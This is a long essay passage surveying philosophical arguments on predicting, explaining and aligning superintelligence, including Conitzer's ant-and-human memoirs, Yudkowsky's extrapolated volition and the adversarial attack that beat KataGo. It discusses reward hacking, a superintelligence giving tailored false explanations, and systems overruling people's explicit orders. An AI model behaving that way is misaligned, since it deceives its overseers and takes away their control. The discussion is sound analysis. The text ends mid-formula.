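Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to prove his claim that nobody could consistently predict a superintelligence's specific actions, even if they knew its goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
2. Suppose that a person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. That person could then make the same decisions.
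4. A person who could make the same decisions would be as smart as the superintelligence.
5. This contradicts the definition, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The argument is most convincing if step 2 means predicting every decision. But then it shows only that a person would fail to predict at least one. A club player who guessed 39 of an engine's 40 moves in a game would still not be as good as the engine if the fortieth was the move that won. Some decisions are also easy to predict. A beginner who sees that the engine has only one way to give checkmate next move can be sure it will play that move, even though she is a much weaker player.

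Step 4 also doesn't follow if the person has help. A reader of Arbital's entry on Vinge's principle pointed out that somebody could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact moves. This would take far too long to be useful, but a second copy of the program could do it quickly. Neither method would make the person any better at chess. Arbital's version of the principle covers only predictions made without "machine aid", but Yampolskiy's proof has no such exception. Developers can also run a copy of an AI system to see what it does, although they learn only how it behaves in the situations they try. Running a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe could itself be dangerous.

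The proof does not apply to predictions about a system's goals, limits or results. Step 3 fails because knowing that an engine will win doesn't allow anyone to choose its moves. Neither does knowing that it will never move a bishop like a rook, or that it will stop playing when someone cuts the power.

Yampolskiy accepts much of this. He says that unpredictability limits how good statistical predictions can be, but that they can still be better than random. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, finding the exact future state requires running every step, but the large-scale pattern is still predictable.

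He nevertheless concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. That doesn't follow from the proof, because nobody needs to predict which move a chess program will choose if every move available to it is harmless. His conclusion also assumes that nobody could reliably limit a superintelligence to harmless actions. That may be true, but it is a claim about control rather than prediction.

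### What might still be predictable

Vinge's early claim was broader than the principle named after him. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he described science-fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future", with the unknowable beyond it. The economist Robin Hanson later collected comments on Vinge's ideas from 13 people for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998). Yampolskiy quotes two of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thought that Vinge had gone too far.

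Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, he thought people could use economic theory to predict some of their behaviour. He also suggested that people could predict the long-run future from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence, because it would have the technology to make the world fit those values. They would then need to consider only a few possible futures, one for each set of values the builders were likely to have.

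The prediction from values is the most ambitious and the least secure, because it assumes that the builders' values end up in the machine. If training can produce a system that seeks approval when its developers wanted it to be helpful, we may not be able to predict much of what the system will do from what its developers valued. The prediction about space has a better basis, because more material and energy would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. But it would fail for a system whose goal was modest or local.

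Nielsen's approach was to exclude possibilities. The laws of physics would rule some things out even for a superintelligence that could do anything they allow. This limit holds whatever the system wants, so it is more reliable than a prediction based on the system's values, but it is less useful for safety because the laws of physics do not rule out human extinction. People may also be wrong about the laws. Yampolskiy quotes a passage from Arbital with this objection: why should ours be the first generation to know the true laws, when people in the 10th century could not have set limits on what people in the 20th would do?

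Vinge's reply, *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), was more cautious. He said that superhuman intelligence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, which Bostrom and Nielsen could both accept.

The confidence that a stronger chess player will win also carries over only partly to the real world. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that in chaotic systems a small initial uncertainty can make reliable prediction impossible for any intelligence, although statistics about the system may remain predictable. A chess engine always has the exact position of every piece, but a superintelligence whose goal was a dry day in London a year from now might be unable to predict which of its actions would help. People could then be confident about its goal and still be unsure of the outcome.

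### Whether prediction is more basic than alignment

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than aligning them. They start with a set of acceptable outcomes, such as all those in which humanity survives or all those in which the system tells its operators the truth. The prediction problem is to find a method for telling whether running a given system will lead to an outcome in that set. They argue that nobody can know that a system is aligned without knowing what it will work towards, so solving alignment requires solving prediction.

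People don't have to predict the next move of AlphaGo, the Go program, if they know that it is trying to win. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every output, but they object that people have no independent way to find out the system's goal. They consider three accounts of what a goal is.

They think it is circular to predict behaviour from a goal if the goal is just a summary of what a system tends to do, as when we say that rabbits want carrots because they eat them. If a goal is something the system learns in training, developers may not know what it learned. In their example, a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth might have learned to find the square, or it might have learned to prefer red ground, in which case it could start painting the floor once somebody gave it red paint. Finally, if programmers could write a goal directly into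 a system, knowing that goal would solve the prediction problem, but they regard writing goals in directly as a fantasy for the kinds of AI likely to become generally intelligent.

The robot is a good example of what the chess comparison leaves out, but the charge of circularity is too strong. Someone who has watched many rabbits eat carrots can predict by ordinary induction that the next one will too. Induction isn't circular, though it can go wrong in new circumstances, as it did for Russell's chicken.

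The claim that prediction is more basic is also partly a matter of definition. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that if people could reliably specify a system's goals, they would be close to solving the prediction problem. But specifying goals is a large part of alignment, so progress on either problem would help with the other. Their argument does establish the narrower claim that developers could build an aligned system by luck but could not justifiably call it safe without predicting something about what it will do.

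They also argue that the prediction problem has no solution. No intelligent system, they say, can be certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If a method for predicting a system's safety existed, a sufficiently intelligent system could apply it to itself and learn in advance what it will decide. They conclude that no such method can exist.

This has a gap like the one in Yampolskiy's proof. The method only has to show that the system's decision will fall within an acceptable set, which is different from knowing the decision. A chess program could contain a proof that it will always choose a legal move and still have to work out which one.

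Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum limit the argument to predictions made with certainty. They accept that it does not rule out predictions with high probability, since a person can be fairly sure that she won't have ice cream for dinner without thinking about it in detail. They are similarly careful about an earlier result by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, who showed that no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is safe. No procedure can decide whether every possible program works as a calculator either, yet people make reliable calculators.

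One of their two reasons for remaining doubtful about probabilistic prediction is the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result that they take to mean that anything controlling a system must have the same structure as that system. A controller for an advanced AI would then be about as complex as the AI, and perhaps as dangerous. This requirement seems too strong, since a thermostat regulates a room's temperature without containing anything like a full model of the room.

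The other reason is more persuasive. Because the stakes are so high, they want any probabilistic prediction to come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no method that provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent. An Elo rating is trustworthy because a player's past games closely resemble the next one. To be similarly confident in an AI system, overseers would need evidence from situations like those in which it could do serious harm.

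## Ants instructing humans: goals stated in concepts that are too narrow

Unlike chess players, who use engines with goals already set by programmers, people who build a superintelligence would have to choose its goal and express it in concepts they understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer (2025) asks whether they could do this sensibly even if the system obeyed them. Nobody can describe an option that humans could never have thought of, so he imagines a world in which ants give the instructions and humans carry them out.

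The final version of Conitzer's chapter appeared in January 2026 in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, 2026). The series usually pairs opposing essays, but Conitzer's is the only chapter under the question "Can We Solve the Value Alignment Problem?" In their introduction, Nyholm and colleagues call the difficulty a "deep epistemic mismatch", because a superintelligence may have options that people cannot understand.

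### What Conitzer sets aside

Conitzer defines alignment as humans doing what the ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. A human who cared for ants according to human ideas of what is good for them would not count as aligned. He chose this definition because people who talk about aligning AI usually expect to have a real say in what happens, rather than leave everything to the machine and hope for the best.

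He assumes each kind of alignment he describes is technically possible and doesn't explain how ants could have gained such influence over humans. He also leaves open whether the humans ought to be free, though he accepts that the moral status of AI is a serious question. Under his "no cyborgs and no biohacking" assumption, the ants can communicate with humans and benefit from what humans know, but nobody improves the ants' brains.

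He also mostly ignores the danger that a system will take instructions too literally. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* illustrates that danger with an old computer that had a command called "Do What I Mean". When a programmer mistyped something, the computer guessed what she had meant, and it was right surprisingly often. This could only work because she had meant something, whereas an ant has no intention about antifungal medicine that a helpful human could guess.

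In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad divide alignment into a technical problem and the normative problem of which values to give AI systems. Conitzer assumes the technical problem is solved. His question bears on the normative one, since people may be unable to state values that give any guidance about options they have no concepts for.

### The seven memoirs

Conitzer tells the story through seven short memoirs by humans, each from a world with a different kind of alignment. In several of them a fungus is killing the ants.

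The humans in the first memoir help with tasks that ants understand. They build bridges and spear any anteater that comes near a colony, but never study anything beyond those tasks. When ants start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know how to respond, or even whether they should. They carry on with their usual work while the colonies collapse.

The humans in the second memoir can act much more freely, but they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near ant colonies. They therefore cover much of the land with anteater farms, release the animals beside the colonies, and then spear them. The humans are sad when an anteater sometimes eats a lot of ants first, but on average the arrangement gives them as much satisfaction as possible.

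AI researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the designers did not want. It is also known as the King Midas problem, after the king who wished for gold and turned the people he loved into it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) adds that people make the same mistake when they maximise a proxy for something they value. The paper also describes an alternative from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who thought achieving a goal meant keeping many connected variables within acceptable limits. The ants might, for example, limit how many of them may die in a day, but they could set limits only on things they had concepts for.

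In the best-known story about reward hacking, a superintelligence told to make paperclips turns everything into paperclips, including people. Anyone can see what was wrong with that instruction, but Conitzer's ants could not have foreseen the anteater farms, or understood an explanation of them afterwards, because they have no concept of a farm. He thinks people might likewise never find out what a superintelligence had done to them. That seems a little too pessimistic, because even an ant might notice that far more ants were being eaten.

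In the third memoir, the humans may study whatever they like in their spare time, but they still help the ants only in the old ways. They soon identify the fungus but do nothing with the discovery. As the colonies collapse, the humans have fewer bridges to build and more time for research. Conitzer says an AI system could behave this way if it were trained to copy demonstrations, or forbidden to act on theories that its instructors can't understand.

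The fourth memoir is about humans who may only give advice. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, but find it impossible to explain infectious disease. Their role corresponds to that of an AI system that only answers questions. Conitzer cites a detailed proposal for such a system, "Scientist AI", by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. The humans in the memoir may have given up too soon. A person who has never heard of germs can follow advice to boil water, and humans who can warn ants about a predator might likewise be able to warn them about an infected ant.

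The humans in the fifth memoir can act on what they have learned, but only in ways the ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony and keep other ants from going near them. They are not allowed to develop an antifungal, because it is too far beyond anything ants could understand, and many colonies eventually collapse. The restriction might not even prevent abuse, since, as Conitzer points out, the humans could steer healthy ants towards anteaters to enjoy a last-minute rescue.

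By the sixth memoir, the humans have covered much of Mars with laboratories and are expanding through the galaxy, all for the safety of the ants. They guard against new diseases, are starting to deal with meteorites and volcanoes, and hope one day to move the Earth as the sun changes. But "the Ant Hill" is a sacred concept, so the humans can't alter an ant hill or take the ants into space. The ants are safe, but they can never have anything that requires a slightly different ant hill, even if they would like it.

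Conitzer also doubts that anyone could separate what is sacred from what is open to change. Some protected concepts may not match anything real. For example, people may care about what happens to ghosts, and an AI system that realises ghosts don't exist would be in a difficult position.

In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that they would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop faster. Engineers then build the spaceships. The council stopped asking the ants about such things long ago and relies on its interpretation of their behaviour.

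Conitzer links the council to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that an AI system should be uncertain about what people want and learn it from what they do. According to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), Russell hopes that this uncertainty would make a very advanced system defer to people and let them switch it off. Conitzer worries that an ant would have to become a different kind of creature to understand space travel, so the question of what it would want may have no answer. The council could give up on that question and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

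### The argument step by step

The memoirs support an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence would have options that people could not have thought of and that human concepts fit badly.
2. People can give instructions only in human concepts.
3. They must therefore either restrict the system to options they would recognise or let it choose among options they wouldn't.
4. If they restrict it, they lose much of the help it could give them, perhaps including help against dangers they don't understand.
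5. If they let it choose, it may follow their instructions in ways they would hate, or it may have to decide for itself what they would want.
6. No way of instructing it is therefore completely satisfactory.

The first premise depends on the gap in intelligence between people and AI being like the one between ants and people, and Conitzer himself lists several more modest kinds of AI for which this would not be true. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, since very few arrangements are completely satisfactory. Conitzer admits that his seven memoirs may not cover every possibility, and says he would be very interested if someone found a kind of alignment that avoided all the problems.

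Unlike the comparison with laboratory rats, this analogy has an invented source case. Nobody has seen humans obey ants, so the memoirs are not evidence of how that would turn out. They can still pass the first part of the causal test, because the ants' lack of a concept of infection would plausibly explain why they never ask for an antifungal. The second part is harder, because people might be able to give better instructions than ants could, given the differences between them.

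### Whether partial benefits are enough

Conitzer accepts that some of the memoirs might describe outcomes people could settle for, as long as they were honest about what they were giving up. The ants in the first memoir still get their bridges and protection from anteaters, and the fungus would have killed them even without humans. The same is true in the third, fourth and fifth memoirs. Only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than without any help.

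The restrictive kinds of alignment fail by withholding benefits rather than by causing a catastrophe, but a withheld benefit can be enormous. An ant colony dying of a fungus would need the withheld treatment to survive, so it would find the restriction hard to keep. People might find it just as hard if an AI system had a cure for cancer that no doctor could understand.

People might be able to allow an action they don't understand if they can first test it on a small scale and judge the results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see that it relieved pain. For the ants, a test would mean treating a few colonies with the antifungal and comparing them with untreated ones. None of the seven memoirs includes a rule like this, perhaps because ants couldn't run such a test. Testing would not work for an action that is irreversible, takes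 effect only after many years or has to happen everywhere at once, and such actions may include some of the most important things a superintelligence could do.

### Language and general concepts

People can also give instructions that cover cases they have never thought of. A law against poisoning applies to poisons invented after it was passed. If the ants could say "don't let us die of disease", the humans could develop the antifungal without the ants knowing what a fungus is. The sixth memoir comes close to such an instruction, because the humans there may protect the ants by almost any means and have no trouble with disease. The deaths in the earlier memoirs are therefore a good argument against confining a system to familiar actions, but a weaker one against every instruction that uses the instructor's concepts.

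Conitzer finds it fairly plausible that language and culture, perhaps with help from AI, could keep extending what humans understand, but he does not see how anyone could be confident that nothing important is permanently beyond us. His example is quantum physics, which is still unintuitive a century after physicists developed it. But people can do a lot without intuition. Engineers use quantum physics to design lasers, and a regulator can limit a laser's power because she knows that it could damage someone's eyes.

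General concepts become less reliable in very unfamiliar cases. Suppose a superintelligence offers to scan people's brains, in a process that destroys the brains, and run the copies on a computer. People who agree about what "harm" means in ordinary life might disagree about whether this would kill anyone. The word isn't precise enough to settle the matter, so the system would have to choose an interpretation.

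A strict consent rule has a different problem, which is that it would forbid the antifungal as well as the spaceships, because a patient can't give informed consent to a treatment that nobody can explain to her. In practice, doctors operate without consent on an unconscious patient who is bleeding to death, because they assume she would want to live. They act on what she would say if she could, which is a modest version of what Conitzer's council does.

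### Preferences about things nobody has imagined

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a more ambitious version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, long before Conitzer invented the council. He thought it would be a mistake to give an AI a short list of moral principles. Human psychology has hundreds of drives, so a system that served ten of them would disregard the others, perhaps by keeping people safe at the cost of their liberty. This could happen even if the programmers understood every word of the list, because they might leave out something they hadn't thought of.

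Yudkowsky began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred would choose box B if he knew the facts, so in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of want his "volition". Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had matured further together and were more like the people they wish they were, insofar as their wishes would agree. The AI would first use this to find out what process people would want to guide the future, and might then have to replace itself with that process.

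In another example, Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of paperclips or the solar system. Yudkowsky says that Fred still wouldn't want an AI to fill the solar system with paperclips. This seems right, because Fred and everyone he loves would die, and he understands what that means. A person can therefore have a preference about something she has never conceived of if it would affect something she already cares about. In the same way, the ants' preference for staying alive supports using the antifungal.

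It is much less clear that such a preference exists when the option offers something entirely new. A farmer in 1700 would have wanted an anaesthetic before a tooth extraction, because he didn't want to be in pain. But nothing he wanted then determines whether he would have wanted to spend his evenings playing video games. He might have come to love or despise them, depending on how he got to know them. The ants' trip at close to the speed of light is a far more extreme example of the same problem. Conitzer's doubts about the council are therefore convincing for opportunities of this kind, but not for the fungus.

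Yudkowsky was aware of the problem, and used the word "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person who holds it. At long distance, the wish would be "blankly incomprehensible" to that person. He suggested that in such cases an AI should give much more weight to a "don't" than to a "do". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't grasp. The AI shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. Under this rule, the council might veto a change to the ants' world, but it should not have launched any ants into space.

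Yudkowsky also wanted a young AI to leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut itself down if it found people's wishes too chaotic to extrapolate. The council went ahead despite its members' disagreements. However, Yudkowsky revised the proposal while writing it. By the end, he saw the rule about "do" and "don't" as something people might want later, and was no longer sure it belonged in the AI's starting design.

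Infants are a closer analogy to the ants. Yudkowsky pointed out that if an AI extrapolated only a baby's own wishes, they might not include growing into an adult human, because that expectation comes from genes and parents rather than the baby's mind. He preferred to extrapolate the wishes of humanity as a whole, which would include adults' wishes for babies. That works because adults understand what the baby is missing. But there may be no person who understands all of a superintelligence's options, just as no ant understands space travel.

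*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) suggests that humans and superintelligent systems should design their shared values together, which would at least give people a say. It holds that an AI system below a certain level could not take part in the design. The ant comparison raises the opposite worry, that the humans could not follow the discussion.

Any system that acts on extrapolated wishes may also refuse what people ask for. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) calls it a paradox that such a system could answer a person's explicit order with "no" because it was trying to do what she really wanted. Yudkowsky thought that, among humans, Fred's disagreement should settle the matter once he has heard the argument, since people are too ready to interfere in other people's lives for their own good. He did not think the same rule suited a powerful AI that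 would grant a disastrous wish. Immediate approval isn't a reliable test either. He noted that many people in 1800 would have been horrified by interracial marriage. A system that overruled them might be right, but they would have lost some control over what it did.

### Moral realism and "philosophy-complete" problems

If people's wishes don't settle what a superintelligence should do, perhaps it could do what is right. Conitzer thinks the prospects for this depend on whether moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong, is true. If it is, a superintelligence would probably be better than we are at discovering those facts, and could use them to fill the gaps in our instructions. If there are no such facts, Conitzer expects unintended results such as the anteater farms to be harder to avoid.

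Even if moral realism were true, that would not be enough to make people safe. A system might know what is right and not do it, although Conitzer hopes it would be inclined to, perhaps with some help from alignment. People might also dislike what turns out to be right. He asks whether we would accept letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards if that were the right thing to do.

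A lack of moral facts would be less of a problem than he suggests, because there would still be facts about what people want. A gardener doesn't need a theory of ethics to learn that her employer would like the roses pruned. Moral facts would matter most where people's wishes don't settle the question, as with the ants and space travel. Yudkowsky hoped to avoid betting on whether moral facts exist. He thought that if some moral argument would convince every human who listened with an open mind, his extrapolation would find it. This would work only for moral truths that could persuade people, and a moral realist may think that some could not.

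Conitzer thinks several philosophical questions bear on alignment, including whether moral realism is true and whether an outsider can know what it is like to be a particular creature. He suggests that aligning a superintelligence may be a "philosophy-complete" problem, meaning that doing it really well would require solving every sensible problem in philosophy.

Conitzer borrowed the term from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a solution to it would provide solutions to all the others. AI researchers informally call a problem "AI-complete" if it is so hard that anyone who solved it could probably solve every problem in AI, and *On Controllability of AI* reports a suggestion that AI safety is one of these. Computer scientists prove that a problem is complete by showing how to convert the others into it. Conitzer offers no such proof for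 philosophy. Alignment raises many philosophical questions, but that does not show that it raises all of them.

Even if Conitzer is right, the practical consequences may be mild. He draws a comparison with NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that is both fast and always exact. Planning delivery routes involves problems of this kind, yet companies find good routes every day without proving that they are the shortest. He thinks people might still find reasonably good ways to align a superintelligence, perhaps with help from less advanced AI or after a long period of reflection, if they can avoid racing each other to build it.

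## Whether the gap between humans and AI resembles a gap between species

No amount of teaching would let a rat understand brain research or an ant understand infection. People who apply these comparisons to AI assume that there are also things humans can never understand. They usually also assume that intelligence is a single scale, with ants near the bottom, people higher up and a superintelligence far above people. Both assumptions are disputable, and experiments in which an AI system taught chess to grandmasters provide a little evidence about what people can learn from a machine that outplays them.

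### Whether human understanding has a ceiling

In a prime-number maze, a rat finds food only if it turns right at every junction whose number is prime (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on) and left at all the others. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) says in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that no amount of training would get a rat through one, because it lacks the concept of a prime number. He cites no experiment, but the claim is easy to believe.

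Chomsky thinks that humans must have similar limits, because whatever gives a creature some abilities also rules out others. The genes that let us grow arms and a mammal's eyes prevent us from growing wings and an insect's eyes, and he expects the same to be true of thought. A problem can therefore be a mystery to one kind of creature but not to another. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments, and a differently built intelligence might wonder why we can't solve problems that it finds simple.

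The philosopher Colin McGinn called this kind of limit "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to something if it could never form the concepts needed to understand it. McGinn's example was how the brain produces consciousness, which he thought had a natural explanation that human minds cannot reach. If human minds were closed to an AI system's goal, people could not understand the goal even if it were not concealed.

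The argument from biology makes it likely that human understanding has some limit, but it doesn't show where the limit is, or that the goals of AI systems are beyond it. People can sometimes get around biological limits, as we did by building aeroplanes when we couldn't grow wings. People have also often been wrong about what other species can't do. The magazine Asterisk describes researchers who concluded that gibbons couldn't use tools because the animals showed no interest in tools placed on the ground. Gibbons live in trees and have hands adapted for swinging, and they readily used the tools when someone hung them from a branch. Elephants at first failed a test of whether they recognise themselves in a mirror because the mirrors were too small. These cases don't suggest that rats could learn about primes, but they are a reason to distrust anyone who claims to know exactly where a limit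 is.

The physicist David Deutsch argues instead, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), that humans can in principle understand anything that can be explained. On his account, people can keep inventing new explanations, and a machine with more speed and memory would only carry out computations that a person could carry out with enough time and paper. The difference between us and a superintelligence would then be one of degree, unlike the difference between us and rats.

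Chomsky replies that the search for better explanations may be infinite and still have limits. English, for example, has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek. This shows that endless progress could leave permanent gaps, not that it will. Deutsch's point about computation also has a weakness, because a person can carry out a computation without understanding it, for example by working out Deep Blue's moves on paper.

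An overseer may not need to understand an AI system in the fullest sense. Chomsky recounts that scientists in Newton's time thought they understood something only if they could explain it as parts pushing on one another, as in a clock. Gravity acts without contact, an idea Newton called "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. He could still calculate a planet's path. Scientists eventually gave up trying to picture how the world works and settled for theories they could understand. An overseer might similarly be able to predict what an AI system will try to obtain while finding its way of thinking bizarre.

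*Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, is more optimistic about what people could eventually understand. It points out that people who declare something beyond science have an extremely poor record. As late as 1903, the physicist Lord Kelvin believed that life involved a "vital principle" beyond physics and chemistry. We know what fire is, even though we may never be able to predict which ember will float away from a burning log. Intelligence also shows regularities, which suggest that there is something to understand.

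That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because an answer eventually exposes the mistake when someone wrongly calls a question unanswerable, while a question humans really couldn't answer would keep looking like an unsolved problem. The argument also concerns the general principles of intelligence, and If Anyone Builds It accepts that scientists might still find ChatGPT hard to understand after decades of study. It adds that a superintelligence could kill people whether or not they could understand it, so the book's case for danger does not depend on human understanding having a limit.

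### Accurate explanations that nobody can follow

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, applies the idea of a ceiling on human understanding to AI. He claims that some of a superintelligence's decisions have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that no human could completely understand some of the accurate explanations that do exist.

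His example is a neural network that decides whether to give people mortgages, using 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and every number inside the network would be accurate but useless. The applicant could follow an explanation that lists only the two most important facts, but it would omit 98 others that contributed, and the network might have made a different decision based on those two alone.

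Yampolskiy supports this with a result about compression. There are 2^N strings of N binary digits, but the number of shorter strings, including the empty one, is only:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(N−1) = 2^N − 1

There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter binary strings, counting the empty one, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. If a useful explanation is a shortened version of the system's whole computation, then some decisions can't have a useful explanation.

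But the result shows only that some strings resist compression, not that the decisions people care about are among them. A rule that rejects everyone who earns less than £20,000, for example, can be stated in half a sentence. The demand for complete accuracy is also far stricter than what people ask of other explanations. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a car's differential, the gears that let the wheels turn at different speeds. Someone who understands how the gears fit together can predict how they will turn but not when a worn tooth will slip, and she knows that her model doesn't cover that.

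A mortgage applicant rejected by a neural network might want to know whether she would have been approved if she had earned £5,000 more. The bank can find out by running the network again with the higher figure. The answer is short and correct, even though it leaves out nearly all of the computation. An overseer may often have questions of this kind, such as whether a system would have given the same advice if it had expected nobody to check.

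Yampolskiy also uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that some true statements of arithmetic have no proof within a given system of axioms. If explaining a decision means proving it correct, some decisions will have no explanation. Requiring proof again sets the standard for an explanation too high. A doctor who says she prescribed a drug because it did well in three trials has explained her decision without proving that the drug will work.

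Yampolskiy considers a system that makes only decisions it can explain, and rejects the idea because the system would sometimes have to pass over a better decision. He thinks this could be unsafe. That may be true in some cases, but a bank might reasonably accept slightly less accurate lending decisions if its staff could check the reasons for them.

Parents tell a small child that the stork brings babies, and Yampolskiy expects a superintelligence to have even more trouble explaining some of its decisions to the cleverest adult. It could also tailor a false explanation to a particular listener's weaknesses. This danger does not depend on any limit to human understanding, because a person able to understand the truth can still believe a lie.

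### Impossible in principle or only in the time available

Yampolskiy concedes that people with infinite time might be able to follow a superintelligence's explanations, but says that they will fail "in practice". His claim is therefore partly about time, which makes the comparison with a rat misleading, because a rat would do no better in the prime-number maze with a thousand more years. A person reading a billion numbers inside a neural network at one per second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years, which is impractical but possible.

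The distinction matters because people can make up for a lack of time by dividing the work among a thousand readers, building tools that pick out the important parts, or delaying a decision until somebody has understood it. These methods would not help with a concept that no human could form.

If a system will act in ten minutes, however, an explanation that takes ten years to understand is no more useful to the overseer than one she could never understand. Being able to understand it in principle helps her only if she can make the system wait, so in this case she needs control of the system before she can understand it.

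### Whether intelligence is one scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) reject the common description of AI progress as a climb from narrow AI, which can do only a few kinds of task, to human-level intelligence and then superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are many possible goals and environments, and they argue that combining them into a single score requires arbitrary choices about how much each one counts.

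Suppose a person scores 60 for programming and 80 for working with her hands, while an AI system scores 95 and 20. If the two skills count equally, the person leads overall, 70 to 57.5. If programming counts for 80% of the total, the system leads, 80 to 64. The scores don't determine which weighting is right.

Making human abilities the standard doesn't solve the problem, because people are good at only some of the things an intelligent creature might do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that humans can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. An IQ test doesn't solve it either, because a high score may go along with other abilities in humans but won't necessarily do so in a machine.

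Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" if it thinks or acts as we do, and "strange" if it doesn't. They expect AI to be strange, with superhuman abilities alongside mistakes that few people would make. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant systems", which are far better than humans at some things and far worse at others. Such a system might never pass through a broadly humanlike stage, so anyone waiting for that stage as a warning could miss the arrival of superintelligence.

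These arguments do not show that superintelligence is impossible. A system that scored 95 for programming and 85 for working with its hands would beat the person in the example however the two skills were weighted, so the idea of superintelligence makes sense without a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think AI will probably keep some weaknesses because it is built so differently from a brain, but this prediction doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale.

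Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument counts more strongly against the phrase "as far above us as we are above ants", which suggests that a single measure of distance determines everything, including whether we could understand the system's goals. If abilities vary separately, a system could be far better than us at engineering and still have a goal that a child could understand. People could also struggle to understand a system no more capable than they are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that we find it hard even to work out the goals of octopuses, whose lives and nervous systems are so unlike ours.

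### Superhuman systems with strange weaknesses

Researchers can make an image-recognition program mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people see no difference. Critics have taken this as proof that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel disagree, citing experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the data that people cannot see. Humans also make mistakes when they see optical illusions, and nobody treats those mistakes as evidence that humans lack intelligence.

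In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program specifically to beat KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Human amateurs could defeat the new program, but it won almost all its games against KataGo. Its most reliable method was to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. A human amateur learned the method and used it to beat strong Go programs himself.

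The weakness proved hard to remove. By 2024, some of the same researchers had tried training KataGo on examples of the trap, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and using a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all of them, mostly with variants of the same trap. A later program may well do better, but this case shows that a system can be superhuman in ordinary play and keep a serious weakness even after its developers know about it.

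This weakens the chess comparison a little, since the stronger player does not always win. But relying on such weaknesses for control would be risky. The attacking program found the trap by playing an enormous number of games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. People might not get that much practice against a superintelligence, especially if it noticed what they were doing.

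### What AlphaZero taught four grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, which makes it a good test of whether an AI understands chess differently from humans. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal workings and human chess concepts. At least some chess concepts therefore seem to come from the game rather than from the kind of mind that plays it.

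In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and humans did not, and tried to teach them to people. They started with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with worse ones it had considered.

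A neural network represents a position internally as a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, given by another list of numbers, v. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, written v·z, measures how strongly the concept is present. In the simplest version of the method, they looked for the v that would:

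minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t

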